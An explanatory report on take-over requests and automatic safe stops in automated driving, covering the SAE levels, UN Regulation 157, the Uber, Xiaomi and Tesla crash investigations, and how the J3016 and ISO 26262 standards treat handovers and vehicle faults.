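# Take-over requests and safe stops in automated driving: whether a system may be released without them

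## What is a take-over request, and which systems depend on one?

A take-over request is a signal from an automated driving system that tells the person in the driver's seat to start driving again. It is usually a message on the instrument panel with a sound or vibration. Engineering standards call it a "request to intervene", while United Nations regulations and British law call it a "transition demand". The need for this signal arises in cars that drive themselves only on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. While those conditions last, the person may read messages or watch a film. When they end, or when something in the car breaks, somebody or something has to take charge of the moving car, and in many designs that is still the person in the driver's seat.

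### Who drives, who watches and who deals with failure

A manufacturer can divide three parts of driving between the person and the machine: steering and controlling speed; watching the road and reacting to what happens there; and coping when the automation breaks down or reaches the limit of what it can handle, which engineers call the fallback. The usual vocabulary for this division comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers, wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation on any road that a person could drive). Only levels 2, 3 and 4 matter for take-over requests.

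| | Level 2: supervised assistance | Level 3: conditional automation | Level 4: high automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
| Watching the road and reacting | Driver | System | System |
| Dealing with a fault or a limit | Driver | Person in the driver's seat, on request | System |
| What the person must do | Watch the road all the time | Stay able to respond to a request | Nothing |

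A Level 2 system can follow bends, keep its distance from the car in front and change lanes. In some cars the driver may take both hands off the wheel while it does so. The driver must still watch the road, because the system recognises only some hazards and gives no warning of those it misses. *Level 2 vs Level 3*, a guide for car buyers, therefore separates "hands-free" from "eyes-off", since a hands-free system can still require the driver to look at the road continuously. *Driving Automation Definitions* says that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. Some Level 2 cars brake to a halt if the driver ignores repeated reminders. This guards against inattention, but the driver still has to notice hazards.

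At Level 3 the system also watches the road. The person becomes a fallback user, who may look away but has to stay awake, in the seat and fit to drive. SAE International illustrates the difference between watching and being reachable with a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even though they were not watching it. A fallback user should be reachable in the same way. The fallback user is also expected to react to failures that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre, whether or not the system issues a request.

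At Level 4 the person is a passenger. A Level 4 motorway system may still alert the passenger shortly before the exit, because someone has to drive from there, but SAE International does not count this alert as a request to intervene. If the passenger is asleep, the car brings itself to a safe stop. A robotaxi may likewise contact remote staff for advice, for instance on a way around roadworks, but the system continues to do the driving.

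These levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars. One car can offer Level 2 on the open motorway, Level 3 in a traffic jam and Level 4 in a car park, so the person in the driver's seat can change roles several times in one trip. It is important that they know their current role.

### A handover on a motorway

Suppose a Level 3 system is driving at 100 km/h while the fallback user watches a film on the car's central screen. Several hundred metres ahead are roadworks that the system cannot drive through. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what must happen next in an automated lane-keeping system, a kind of motorway system that may operate at up to 130 km/h.

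1. The sensors pick up the first signs of the roadworks, and the system determines that it will not be able to continue.
2. It issues the request at once, with a visual signal and a sound, a vibration or both. The film stops. A picture of hands on a steering wheel shows the user what to do. The system keeps driving, and it may slow down, but it does not stop unless the traffic or the road forces it to.
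3. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and includes something the user can feel, such as a vibration or a short jerk of the brakes.
4. If the user takes hold of the wheel, the system checks that the user is attentive, for example that the eyes are on the road ahead or on the mirrors. It then switches itself off, and the user is the driver.
5. If the user does not respond, the system begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the car, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s², which is firm but short of emergency braking. It makes for the hard shoulder if it can change lanes safely, and otherwise stops in its own lane.

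The user can take over at any point before the car stops. Once it has stopped, the system switches off, the hazard lights keep flashing, and the car does not move again until somebody drives it. The manoeuvre is meant to reach what engineers call a minimal-risk condition, a stable stop in the least dangerous place available. SAE International describes much the same sequence, but gives no figures beyond "at least several seconds" and treats the automatic stop as optional at Level 3.

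In this example, the driver has ten seconds to take over, during which a car at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres. Whether someone who was absorbed in a film can use that time well is a question for experiments. The regulation requires a system approved for 100 km/h to have a forward detection range of at least 90 metres, which the car covers in a little over three seconds. If a stationary lorry comes into view at that distance, a take-over request is no help, and the system has to brake by itself. Requests can deal with limits that the system detects well in advance, but the system must still be able to avoid a collision in the next few seconds without the driver.

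At Level 2 there may be no such sequence. When the system reaches a limit, it can disengage immediately, perhaps with a chime, because the driver should already be ready to act. A Level 3 user has to put something down, look up and work out what the traffic is doing before steering, so they may be unable to respond in time to a sudden disengagement that a Level 2 driver could handle.

A handover also requires an available driver, so the UN regulation requires the car to keep monitoring the person in the driver's seat. The car must detect at least two separate signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a take-over request. It also issues a request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. These requests can occur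 even when the road is clear, because the system is about to lose the driver as its fallback.

### Three reasons for a request

Apart from requests triggered by the person's own behaviour, take-over requests have three kinds of cause, which differ in how hard they are to detect.

The easiest case is a planned end of the operating conditions. The map shows where the route leaves the motorway, so the system can calculate at the start of the trip when to make the request. The United Nations regulation requires the request to come early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. A car that holds 100 km/h through the ten-second wait and then brakes at 4 m/s² must make the request at least about 375 metres before the exit.

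Unplanned changes are harder to handle. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load that falls from a lorry. The system has to issue the request as soon as it detects the change, but detection is often a matter of degree. SAE International gives the example of a motorway system that needs visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system relies on its map, its other sensors and the path of the car in front. When the lines later disappear for longer, it issues a request. The system therefore has to determine when these substitutes are no longer good enough. This is even harder in heavy rain, which degrades the sensors that have to measure it. *Level 2 vs Level 3* calls a handover in deteriorating conditions the hardest case, and advises against waiting until the system can no longer perceive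 the scene.

The remaining reason is a fault in the system or the vehicle. In SAE International's example, a radar sensor fails and the system can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. It issues a request, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds with its remaining capability. A failure of the power supply or brakes can leave the system less capable than that, so the UN regulation allows the car to begin its minimal-risk manoeuvre immediately, without the ten-second wait. The regulation also allows for the possibility that the system may no longer meet all its normal requirements.

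In all three cases, the system can issue the request only if it first detects that something is wrong. If it does not, the result is a silent failure, in which the system can no longer handle the situation but keeps driving without warning. A fallback user who is looking at a screen will probably notice only when the car crashes or just before.

This problem remains in designs that don't rely on a person to take over. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxis of Waymo, a Level 4 operator, from every freeway in the state after some of them had driven into an active construction closure in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Walford (2026) in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*. No one in those cars had the job of answering a take-over request, but the vehicles still had to recognise a closed road.

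### The question in dispute

A Level 4 robotaxi does not need to ask a passenger for help. A Level 2 driver should already be watching, so a missing warning does not by itself breach the division of responsibility between driver and system. The difficulty arises with systems that let drivers look away but still rely on them to take over.

Level 3 cars are a clear example of systems that depend on take-over requests. China approved its first two models for road use in December 2025, and the person in the driver's seat remains a "fallback user" who has to resume driving on request (Luo and Dong, 2025, *China Launches L3 Automated Driving, But Legal and Safety Risks Persist*). Volkswagen has a permit to test a Level 3 system in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans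 to introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

Not every manufacturer is moving to higher levels of automation. Mercedes-Benz withdrew its Level 3 traffic-jam system in January 2026 in favour of Level 2. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that in December the company is starting to offer American customers, first in a few Californian cities, a driver-assistance system that covers whole journeys but requires the driver to watch the road throughout.

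Some Level 2 systems are also part of the dispute because of how companies market them. Tesla, for example, has marketed a Level 2 system as Full Self-Driving. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the system to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level. The label "Level 2" therefore means that the driver is supposed to be watching, but it is not evidence that drivers do so, especially when the product's name suggests they do not need to.

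The question is whether a maker may release a system to the public if it can neither hand over the driving reliably nor bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. This concerns systems that let the person look away, or that their makers sell as if they did, but that still rely on that person when they reach their limits. Release here means selling the system to ordinary customers or switching it on in cars they already own. It does not include tests with trained drivers who watch the road.

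A system can meet the requirement behind this question with a reliable handover, a reliable safe stop, or both. If a car could stop itself safely wherever and whenever its system operates, it would have the fallback of a Level 4 car, and the take-over request would be a convenience. A car with a reliable handover but no automatic stop depends on a person who is awake and able to respond. Many real designs fall in between. For example, SAE International mentions Level 3 systems that can pull over only when there is a free hard shoulder. Such a car needs a reliable handover at least on stretches where its automatic stop is unreliable.

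A take-over request and an automatic stop together protect against more than either does alone. The automatic stop covers a user who has fallen asleep, and an alert user can steer to a better place than the middle lane. Neither the request nor the stop helps if the system fails to detect that it has reached its limit, because both begin only after that detection. A claim that a handover or a stop is "reliable" therefore has to cover the detection as well as what the car does after the warning.

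## What happened when systems that did not ask, or asked too late, reached the road?

Crashes involving Uber, Xiaomi and Tesla vehicles show what happens when a warning comes late or not at all. Uber was testing a Level 4 system with a paid operator in the driver's seat, while Xiaomi and Tesla had sold Level 2 systems to customers, so none of the crashes involved a Level 3 product. In every case somebody was supposed to be watching the road, and no rule required the maker to provide a take-over request. The crashes are still relevant because each company relied on a person to step in when its system could not handle a situation.

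### Uber's test vehicle in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. One employee sat in the driver's seat, and Uber's procedures required her to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and intervene to prevent a collision. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers. Its investigators had the vehicle's data and a video of the employee's face.

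| Seconds before impact | What the system had registered | What the system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 107 m ahead; the software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Drives on at 71 km/h | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label alternates between "other" and "vehicle" | Drives on | Looks down |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle", still outside the path | Drives on | Looks down |
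| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the lane | Plans to steer around it | Looks down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the path | Holds back the brakes for one second and gives no alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | A collision is still imminent | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looks at the road |
| 0.02 | | Switches off because the operator is steering | Turns the wheel |

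The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

For more than four seconds, the sensors tracked the pedestrian while the software did not predict that she would enter the car's path. Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The system reported no fault during this time, so the failure was silent.

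At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had programmed the system to then suppress braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no signal that this second had begun. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason.

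The system then calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car would brake up to those limits. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The alert therefore sounded only once the system could no longer prevent the crash. In Tempe, the software recognised the danger with 1.2 seconds remaining, too late to stop within its limits. At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s².

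Uber had already built a take-over request for test vehicles about to leave the mapped area. An early sound told the operator to take control, and if nobody did, a second sound followed and the car began to slow down. On the night of the crash, about 19 minutes before the collision, the system signalled that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. If three seconds was typical for her, an alert 1.2 seconds before the collision would also have come too late. A useful warning would have had to come earlier, while the software was still classifying the pedestrian as a stationary object or as a vehicle in the next lane.

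The Volvo came with factory equipment that might have given such a warning. Volvo simulated the crash with its collision-warning and emergency-braking systems active and tried 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes engaged at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the exact count should be treated with some caution. Both Volvo systems switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said that their radars were likely to interfere with each other and that the brake unit could not choose between two sets of commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash. It also removed the one-second delay, and its own simulation showed that the revised software would have started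 braking more than four seconds before impact.

The operator had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. According to streaming service records, a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the impact. In a police test at the same hour a few days later, an officer at the wheel could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 m away. That officer was driving at 8 km/h and knew what to look for, so the test overstates how far away a driver at normal speed would have noticed the pedestrian. Even so, the pedestrian was in plain view throughout the 5.6 seconds.

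The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had some warning of this, having caught 18 operators using their phones at work in the eleven months up to February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It had nonetheless cut the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one in the autumn of 2017.

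Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber itself. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors and the court thus treated the operator as the safeguard, much as Uber had in its design, although the software never signalled when she needed to intervene.

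No rule required Uber's vehicle to request help. The NTSB noted that no federal safety regulations covered such tests, and it listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing causes. Uber was testing the vehicle with a trained employee and had not released it to the public, but the crash shows that a trained operator does not guarantee safety. This operator had completed three weeks of training and had driven the same route in automated mode 73 times. Customers who buy a car with a driver-assistance system get no such preparation.

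### The Xiaomi SU7 in Anhui, 2025

On 29 March 2025 an SU7, an electric saloon from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province and caught fire, killing all three people in it. The car had been travelling at 116 km/h with Navigate on Autopilot switched on, a feature that manages speed, lane changes and slip roads on motorways. Caixin Global's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi's EV Ambitions* (2025) describes the feature as a driving assistance system, which makes it Level 2, so Xiaomi had no duty to provide a take-over request. Chinese regulators tightened their rules for driver assistance only after the crash.

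Xiaomi published part of the car's log within days. According to Carscoops, the system warned "Obstacle ahead" at 22:44:24 and began to brake. One second later the driver took over, turned the wheel 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake pedal to 31 per cent. A second after that, the driver steered back slightly and pressed the pedal to 38 per cent. The website PandaYoo places the impact between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, with a last confirmed speed of about 97 km/h.

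The log records times in whole seconds and gives only a window for the collision, so the interval between warning and impact can be narrowed only to between two and four seconds. Press reports often give a single figure. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) puts it at no more than three seconds. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* says the driver took over within a second and the crash followed three seconds later, for a total of up to four. Both accounts fit the log.

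At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres every second. A good car braking as hard as it can on a dry road, at about 8 m/s², needs roughly four seconds and 65 metres to stop from that speed. Even a driver who braked fully at the moment of the warning would have needed the longest interval consistent with the log to stop in time. This driver pressed the pedal about a third of the way and also tried to steer, and the car slowed by less than 20 km/h before it hit the barrier. In the ten seconds that a Level 3 user normally gets, a car at this speed would have travelled about 320 metres.

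The handover went well by the usual measure, since the driver had control again within about a second. That was faster than the Uber operator's three seconds, but it did not prevent the crash. How quickly a person grasps the wheel is a poor measure of safety unless they still have enough time to understand the scene and respond effectively.

Fortune (2025), summarising Xiaomi's first statement, reported that the car's system had been on for less than 20 minutes and had issued alerts because the driver apparently was not holding the wheel. Those alerts could prompt the driver to hold the wheel again, but they contained no information about the closed lane or the barrier ahead. According to Carscoops, the driver did not own the car, and so may never have received whatever instruction the buyer was given.

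All of this rests on data that Xiaomi selected and released itself. Authorities in the nearby city of Tongling set up a special investigation team, and the case was still open when Shen reported on it in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. Without the full log, we cannot tell when the cameras first had the barrier in view. The system may have recognised the barrier late, or it may have recognised it earlier and delayed the warning. The first fault would require a fix to the perception software, and the second a change to the rules for issuing alerts.

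### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, raises the same problem on a much larger scale. It steers, brakes and follows a route in towns and on motorways, and it relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, then added software to detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' view. An attentive driver can see the fog too, but cannot tell how much of the road the software can no longer detect. Only the car can supply that information, so a warning is useful even at Level 2.

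In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened investigation PE24031 after four crashes in poor visibility. In a letter to Tesla, quoted in ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*, the agency said it would examine whether drivers get enough feedback to decide in real time "when the capability of the system has been exceeded". NHTSA also asked Tesla to describe every visual and audible warning the car gives when it cannot handle poor visibility.

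NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed this first stage on 18 March 2026. By then the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD had failed to detect common conditions that were impairing its view, or had alerted the driver only immediately before the collision. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. A driver relying on the system would have had no reason to suspect trouble, since the car was neither braking for the obstacle nor warning about its cameras.

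The NTSB published a timeline in seconds for the Tempe crash, but NHTSA has not published one for these crashes. It was still seeking one in July 2026, when it sent Tesla 24 further requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). For each kind of obscured view, the agency asked how long FSD takes to recognise the condition once it comes into sight, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asked which conditions FSD cannot recognise at all and, for the nine crashes, how much time passed between the last visibility alert and the impact. If Tesla has these figures, they would show whether a driver could have acted on the warnings.

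According to the same letter, Tesla weakened the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla did this and what tests it ran of the effect on drivers. Without the chime, the alert reaches only drivers who are looking at the screen. There can be good reasons to tone down an alert, though, since people learn to ignore one that sounds too often.

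Tesla also began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it then. Tesla later announced a way of processing the cameras' raw signal, "direct photon counting", that it said eliminates the problem of glare. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

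Nine crashes are few for a system in 3,203,754 vehicles, the number NHTSA (2026) gave when it opened the second stage of the investigation. The true number of crashes may be higher, because limitations in how Tesla labelled its data prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance the cars drove with FSD on, which NHTSA has also requested. The nine cases show that FSD's warning failed in ordinary conditions such as low sun and dust, but not that FSD is more dangerous than an unassisted driver in fog.

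No rule required Tesla to issue a take-over request at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to be watching anyway. NHTSA is still treating the missing warning as a possible safety defect. It defines the alleged defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". A reliable take-over request needs both detection and warning.

### Fewer reminders to watch the road

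Tesla says the driver is responsible at all times. Its manuals require drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel, and it states in a footnote on its website that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. A late warning would matter less if every driver complied, so much depends on whether the car keeps its drivers attentive. But over the past two years, Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have publicly promised to ask less of them.

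In August 2025 Musk wrote that an update would "substantially reduce the need for driver attention", and another public statement that month promised fewer "nags", the reminders shown when a driver looks away for too long. Tesla had also introduced a prompt for tired drivers. One version read "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", according to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from Raja Krishnamoorthi's office.

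In 2025, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla about the prompt and the statements. She asked whether the company still stood by its manuals and how it reconciled them with a feature that recommends FSD to a driver the car has detected as drowsy. She was concerned that the prompt suggests FSD "when the driver may not be capable of continuous supervision", and so implies more automation than a Level 2 system has. A drowsy driver may be less likely to drift off the road with FSD on than without it, but the system would then depend on supervision from someone known to be unfit to provide it, and would leave that person with less to do to stay awake.

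Musk went further in December 2025, when an owner who had been using a phone for some time with version 14.2.1 of the software asked on X whether it was now possible to text and drive. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state, and the reply contradicts Tesla's manuals. Someone who may look at a phone until the traffic gets difficult is effectively a Level 3 fallback user.

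NHTSA's July 2026 letter lists the reply among 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk. The list also includes a claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a recommendation to make espresso on the road. Tesla must state whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more automation than the car has. The agency also asks Tesla to list every activity it considers acceptable while FSD is driving, and to assess how those activities affect a driver's ability to intervene when visibility drops. To answer, Tesla will probably have to either disown Musk's remark or defend it with data on reaction times.

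An NBC News investigation found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about the investigation in September 2026. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) also reports that drivers in California had received 13 citations. The cars track the driver's eyes, head movements and steering, but owners get round this with sunglasses, dolls' heads or photographs of themselves in front of the camera. One owner who sleeps while the system drives told NBC that "the taboo has fallen away" as the software has improved.

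Videos that people choose to post are poor evidence of how common the behaviour is, and some may be staged, but a single genuine case is enough to show that the monitoring can let a car go on driving with nobody awake to correct it. Krishnamoorthi recalled in his letter that NHTSA had similarly concluded that Tesla's older Autopilot system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it took over. He asked whether the agency had tested the cabin camera with drivers who wear sunglasses or cover the lens, and what findings would lead it to declare a defect. He requested an answer by 30 September.

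The visibility investigation was still open in September 2026. NHTSA had upgraded it in March to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the stage at which it gathers technical evidence for deciding whether to seek a recall. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. A separate investigation, covering 2,882,566 cars according to PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes involving its so-called full self-driving*, concerns manoeuvres that may have broken traffic law. A car that misreads a traffic light also fails without warning the driver, and NHTSA asks in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

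## What do the technical standards require?

SAE International's J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, includes a take-over request in the definition of Level 3 only. J3016 classifies systems but does not specify how safe they must be. Separate safety standards address whether a request must arrive in time and whether a car must stop itself if nobody responds, and most of them leave these decisions largely to the manufacturer.

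### A definition is not a safety requirement

SAE International writes that J3016 "is not a specification and imposes no requirements", and that its use is entirely voluntary. SAE gives the example of a system that occasionally relies on a remote person for its fallback. The system is Level 3 because it does not meet the definition of Level 4, but J3016 provides no basis for calling it "non-compliant" or "unsafe".

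A manufacturer that removes the take-over request from a Level 3 motorway system does not violate J3016, but the system no longer fits the description of Level 3. The manufacturer can sell the same sensors and software as Level 2 if it tells drivers to watch the road at all times.

According to SAE International, a system's level reflects the manufacturer's intention, so shortcomings in performance do not automatically change it. A Level 3 system whose take-over requests often come too late is still Level 3. Similarly, a user who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat remains the fallback user, even though a request may not wake them.

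SAE International published a new edition of J3016 on 20 September 2026, which states that the document "is not a safety standard". Its new short description of Level 3 says that a person has to drive after "an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". The 2021 edition had only the name "conditional driving automation" in its place. SAE warns that these short descriptions are not the definitions. The joint SAE and ISO edition still has the 2021 text, which ISO has marked for revision. The detailed provisions below come from the 2021 text.

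### When a Level 3 system has to ask

Under SAE International's J3016, a Level 3 system has to issue a "timely" request when it is about to leave its operating conditions or when a failure in the driving system itself prevents it from driving reliably.

J3016 gives no figure for "timely". The request must leave the user enough time to respond appropriately, and the system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds before it switches off "an appropriate time" after the request. The user decides whether to drive on or bring the car to a stop, so the notice must allow time to make that decision as well as to grasp the wheel. J3016 contains no method for calculating this time and no test of whether a manufacturer's figure is right, so a system that allows five seconds and one that allows thirty would both fit the definition.

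Neither situation covers a system that misreads the road while all its parts are working. J3016 assumes that a Level 3 system can handle anything that happens within its operating conditions. A Level 3 system with the same weakness as Uber's software in Tempe would have had no trigger for a take-over request.

J3016 also, by design, does not require a Level 3 system to detect every failure. The system monitors its own driving, but SAE International relies on the user to notice faults in the rest of the car, such as a broken suspension part or a burst tyre. The user must react to an "evident" failure of this kind even without a request. A Level 3 system must hand over control as soon as the user wants to drive, partly because the user may have felt a defect that the system does not monitor. A Level 4 system, which also monitors the vehicle, may delay the handover until it is out of a tight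 bend.

J3016 does not define "evident". The closest it comes to setting a limit is an example in which the glass falls out of the left door mirror. The user is not expected to notice, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect the system's driving. The wording also varies. The definition of the fallback user mentions only evident failures, while the table that summarises the levels mentions vehicle failures in general.

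Car buyers are unlikely to read either passage. They are more likely to see the one-page chart of the levels that SAE International (2021) produced for the public. Its instruction for Level 3 is "When the feature requests, you must drive". The chart does not mention the duty to react when no request comes. The new short description of Level 3 improves on this by mentioning the alert and the evident malfunction together.

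J3016 also describes monitoring the user as useful at Levels 2 and 3, but neither level's definition requires it. A system can therefore count as Level 3 without being able to check that anyone is awake to hear a take-over request.

### Two names for a stop

J3016 does not require a Level 3 system to be able to stop the car by itself. Understanding what it does provide for means distinguishing two terms that can describe the same event on the road.

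Reaching a minimal-risk condition is part of the fallback. At Level 3 the user is responsible for this and may decide that no stop is needed. At Level 4 the driving system must do it whenever necessary, so a system that can pull over by itself only where there is a free hard shoulder is still Level 3.

A "failure mitigation strategy" is a controlled stop in the car's current path. SAE International treats it as a function of the vehicle, separate from the automated driving system. It applies when the user has not responded to a take-over request for a prolonged time, or after an event so severe that the driving system can no longer control the car. Vehicles at Level 3 or Level 4 "may" have such a strategy, but no level requires one. SAE places it outside the scope of its classification, J3016, which therefore doesn't specify how hard the car should brake or how long it should wait for the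 user.

SAE uses different terms for stops that can look identical to the driver behind. A Level 4 car that brakes to a standstill in its lane may have reached a minimal-risk condition, if that was the best stop available. When a Level 3 car does the same because its user has not responded to a take-over request, SAE calls it failure mitigation. The UN regulation for motorway systems calls that stop a "minimal-risk manoeuvre", so a manufacturer may find different names for it in different documents.

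The distinction determines who is responsible for the fallback. If the manufacturer guarantees a minimal-risk condition, the system is Level 4 and the user is a passenger. If the manufacturer classes the stop as failure mitigation, the system stays at Level 3 and the user still has a duty to respond. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes clearer wording on the line between Levels 3 and 4 as the most important of that year's changes. The line is now clear enough on paper, but it depends on what the manufacturer guarantees, so a Level 3 car and a Level 4 car may stop equally well.

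### A tyre bursts during a film

Suppose a front tyre bursts on a Level 3 car travelling at 100 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway while the person in the driver's seat is watching a film. SAE International gives two similar examples, in which the car pulls to one side or handles badly, and the user feels this, takes over and steers onto the shoulder. One example takes place in stop-and-go traffic and the other gives no speed. Neither mentions what the user was doing beforehand.

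J3016 does not require a take-over request when a tyre fails. The tyre is part of the vehicle, and the system must issue a request only for its own failures or the limits of its operating conditions. Without a request, the only warning is the car's movement, and there is no minimum notice because the "several seconds" begin when the system issues a request.

That may leave very little time. A car 1.9 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the burst tyre pulls it off course by just two degrees, it reaches the lane marking in about 0.8 seconds. The Xiaomi driver in Anhui took over within about a second and Uber's operator once needed three, and both were supposed to be watching the road. The driving system would probably steer against the pull, and the car's stability control would help, so the drift might be much slower. A manufacturer can build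 in this ability and test it, but it doesn't have to do so to call its system Level 3.

If the user does nothing, J3016 does not clearly provide for a stop either. A failure mitigation strategy follows an unanswered request or the collapse of the driving system. After a blow-out, nobody has received a request and the driving system may still be working, so neither condition applies unless the blow-out is so violent that the system loses control of the car.

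A slow puncture is in some ways a harder case. As the tyre loses air, the system gradually increases its steering correction, so someone who is not holding the wheel may not notice the problem. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, Koopman (2021) reports having seen people drive on a completely flat tyre without noticing, even with their hands on the wheel. If the puncture is not evident, the definition of the fallback user does not require the person to react. J3016 does not require a Level 3 system to monitor the tyre either, so on this reading nobody is responsible for noticing the puncture. The summary table, however, omits the word "evident" and would still make the person responsible for dealing with the puncture.

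Most new cars have a tyre-pressure monitor, and a careful manufacturer would have it trigger a take-over request, which J3016 permits but does not require. At Level 4, however, the system itself must deal with vehicle failures. SAE gives the example of a faulty brake that pulls the car to the left. The system recognises the deviation, corrects it and continues at reduced capability until it reaches a minimal-risk condition.

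### Faults, and hazards without a fault

Other standards cover the safety questions that J3016 leaves open. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) lists those that matter for Level 3. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, and UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 cover the overall argument that a system is safe.

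ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead radar sensor or a computer that crashes. For each hazard that a fault could cause, the manufacturer estimates how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver or others could still prevent harm. These estimates determine how rigorous the development has to be, on a scale from A to D, with D the strictest. For a steering fault that could kill someone in a situation that occurs on almost every trip, the hazard is rated B if at least 99 per cent of drivers could keep the car under control, and D if fewer than 90 per cent could.

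This raises the manufacturer's cost of relying on someone who is watching a film. That person could hardly rescue a car whose steering failed without warning, so the manufacturer cannot use their skill to justify a lower rating. A common solution is a second steering motor with its own power supply, which keeps the car in its lane while the user responds to a request. ISO 26262 does not prescribe a take-over request for every system, but if the safety concept depends on the driver doing something, the manufacturer has to specify the action and make sure the driver has the means to carry it out.

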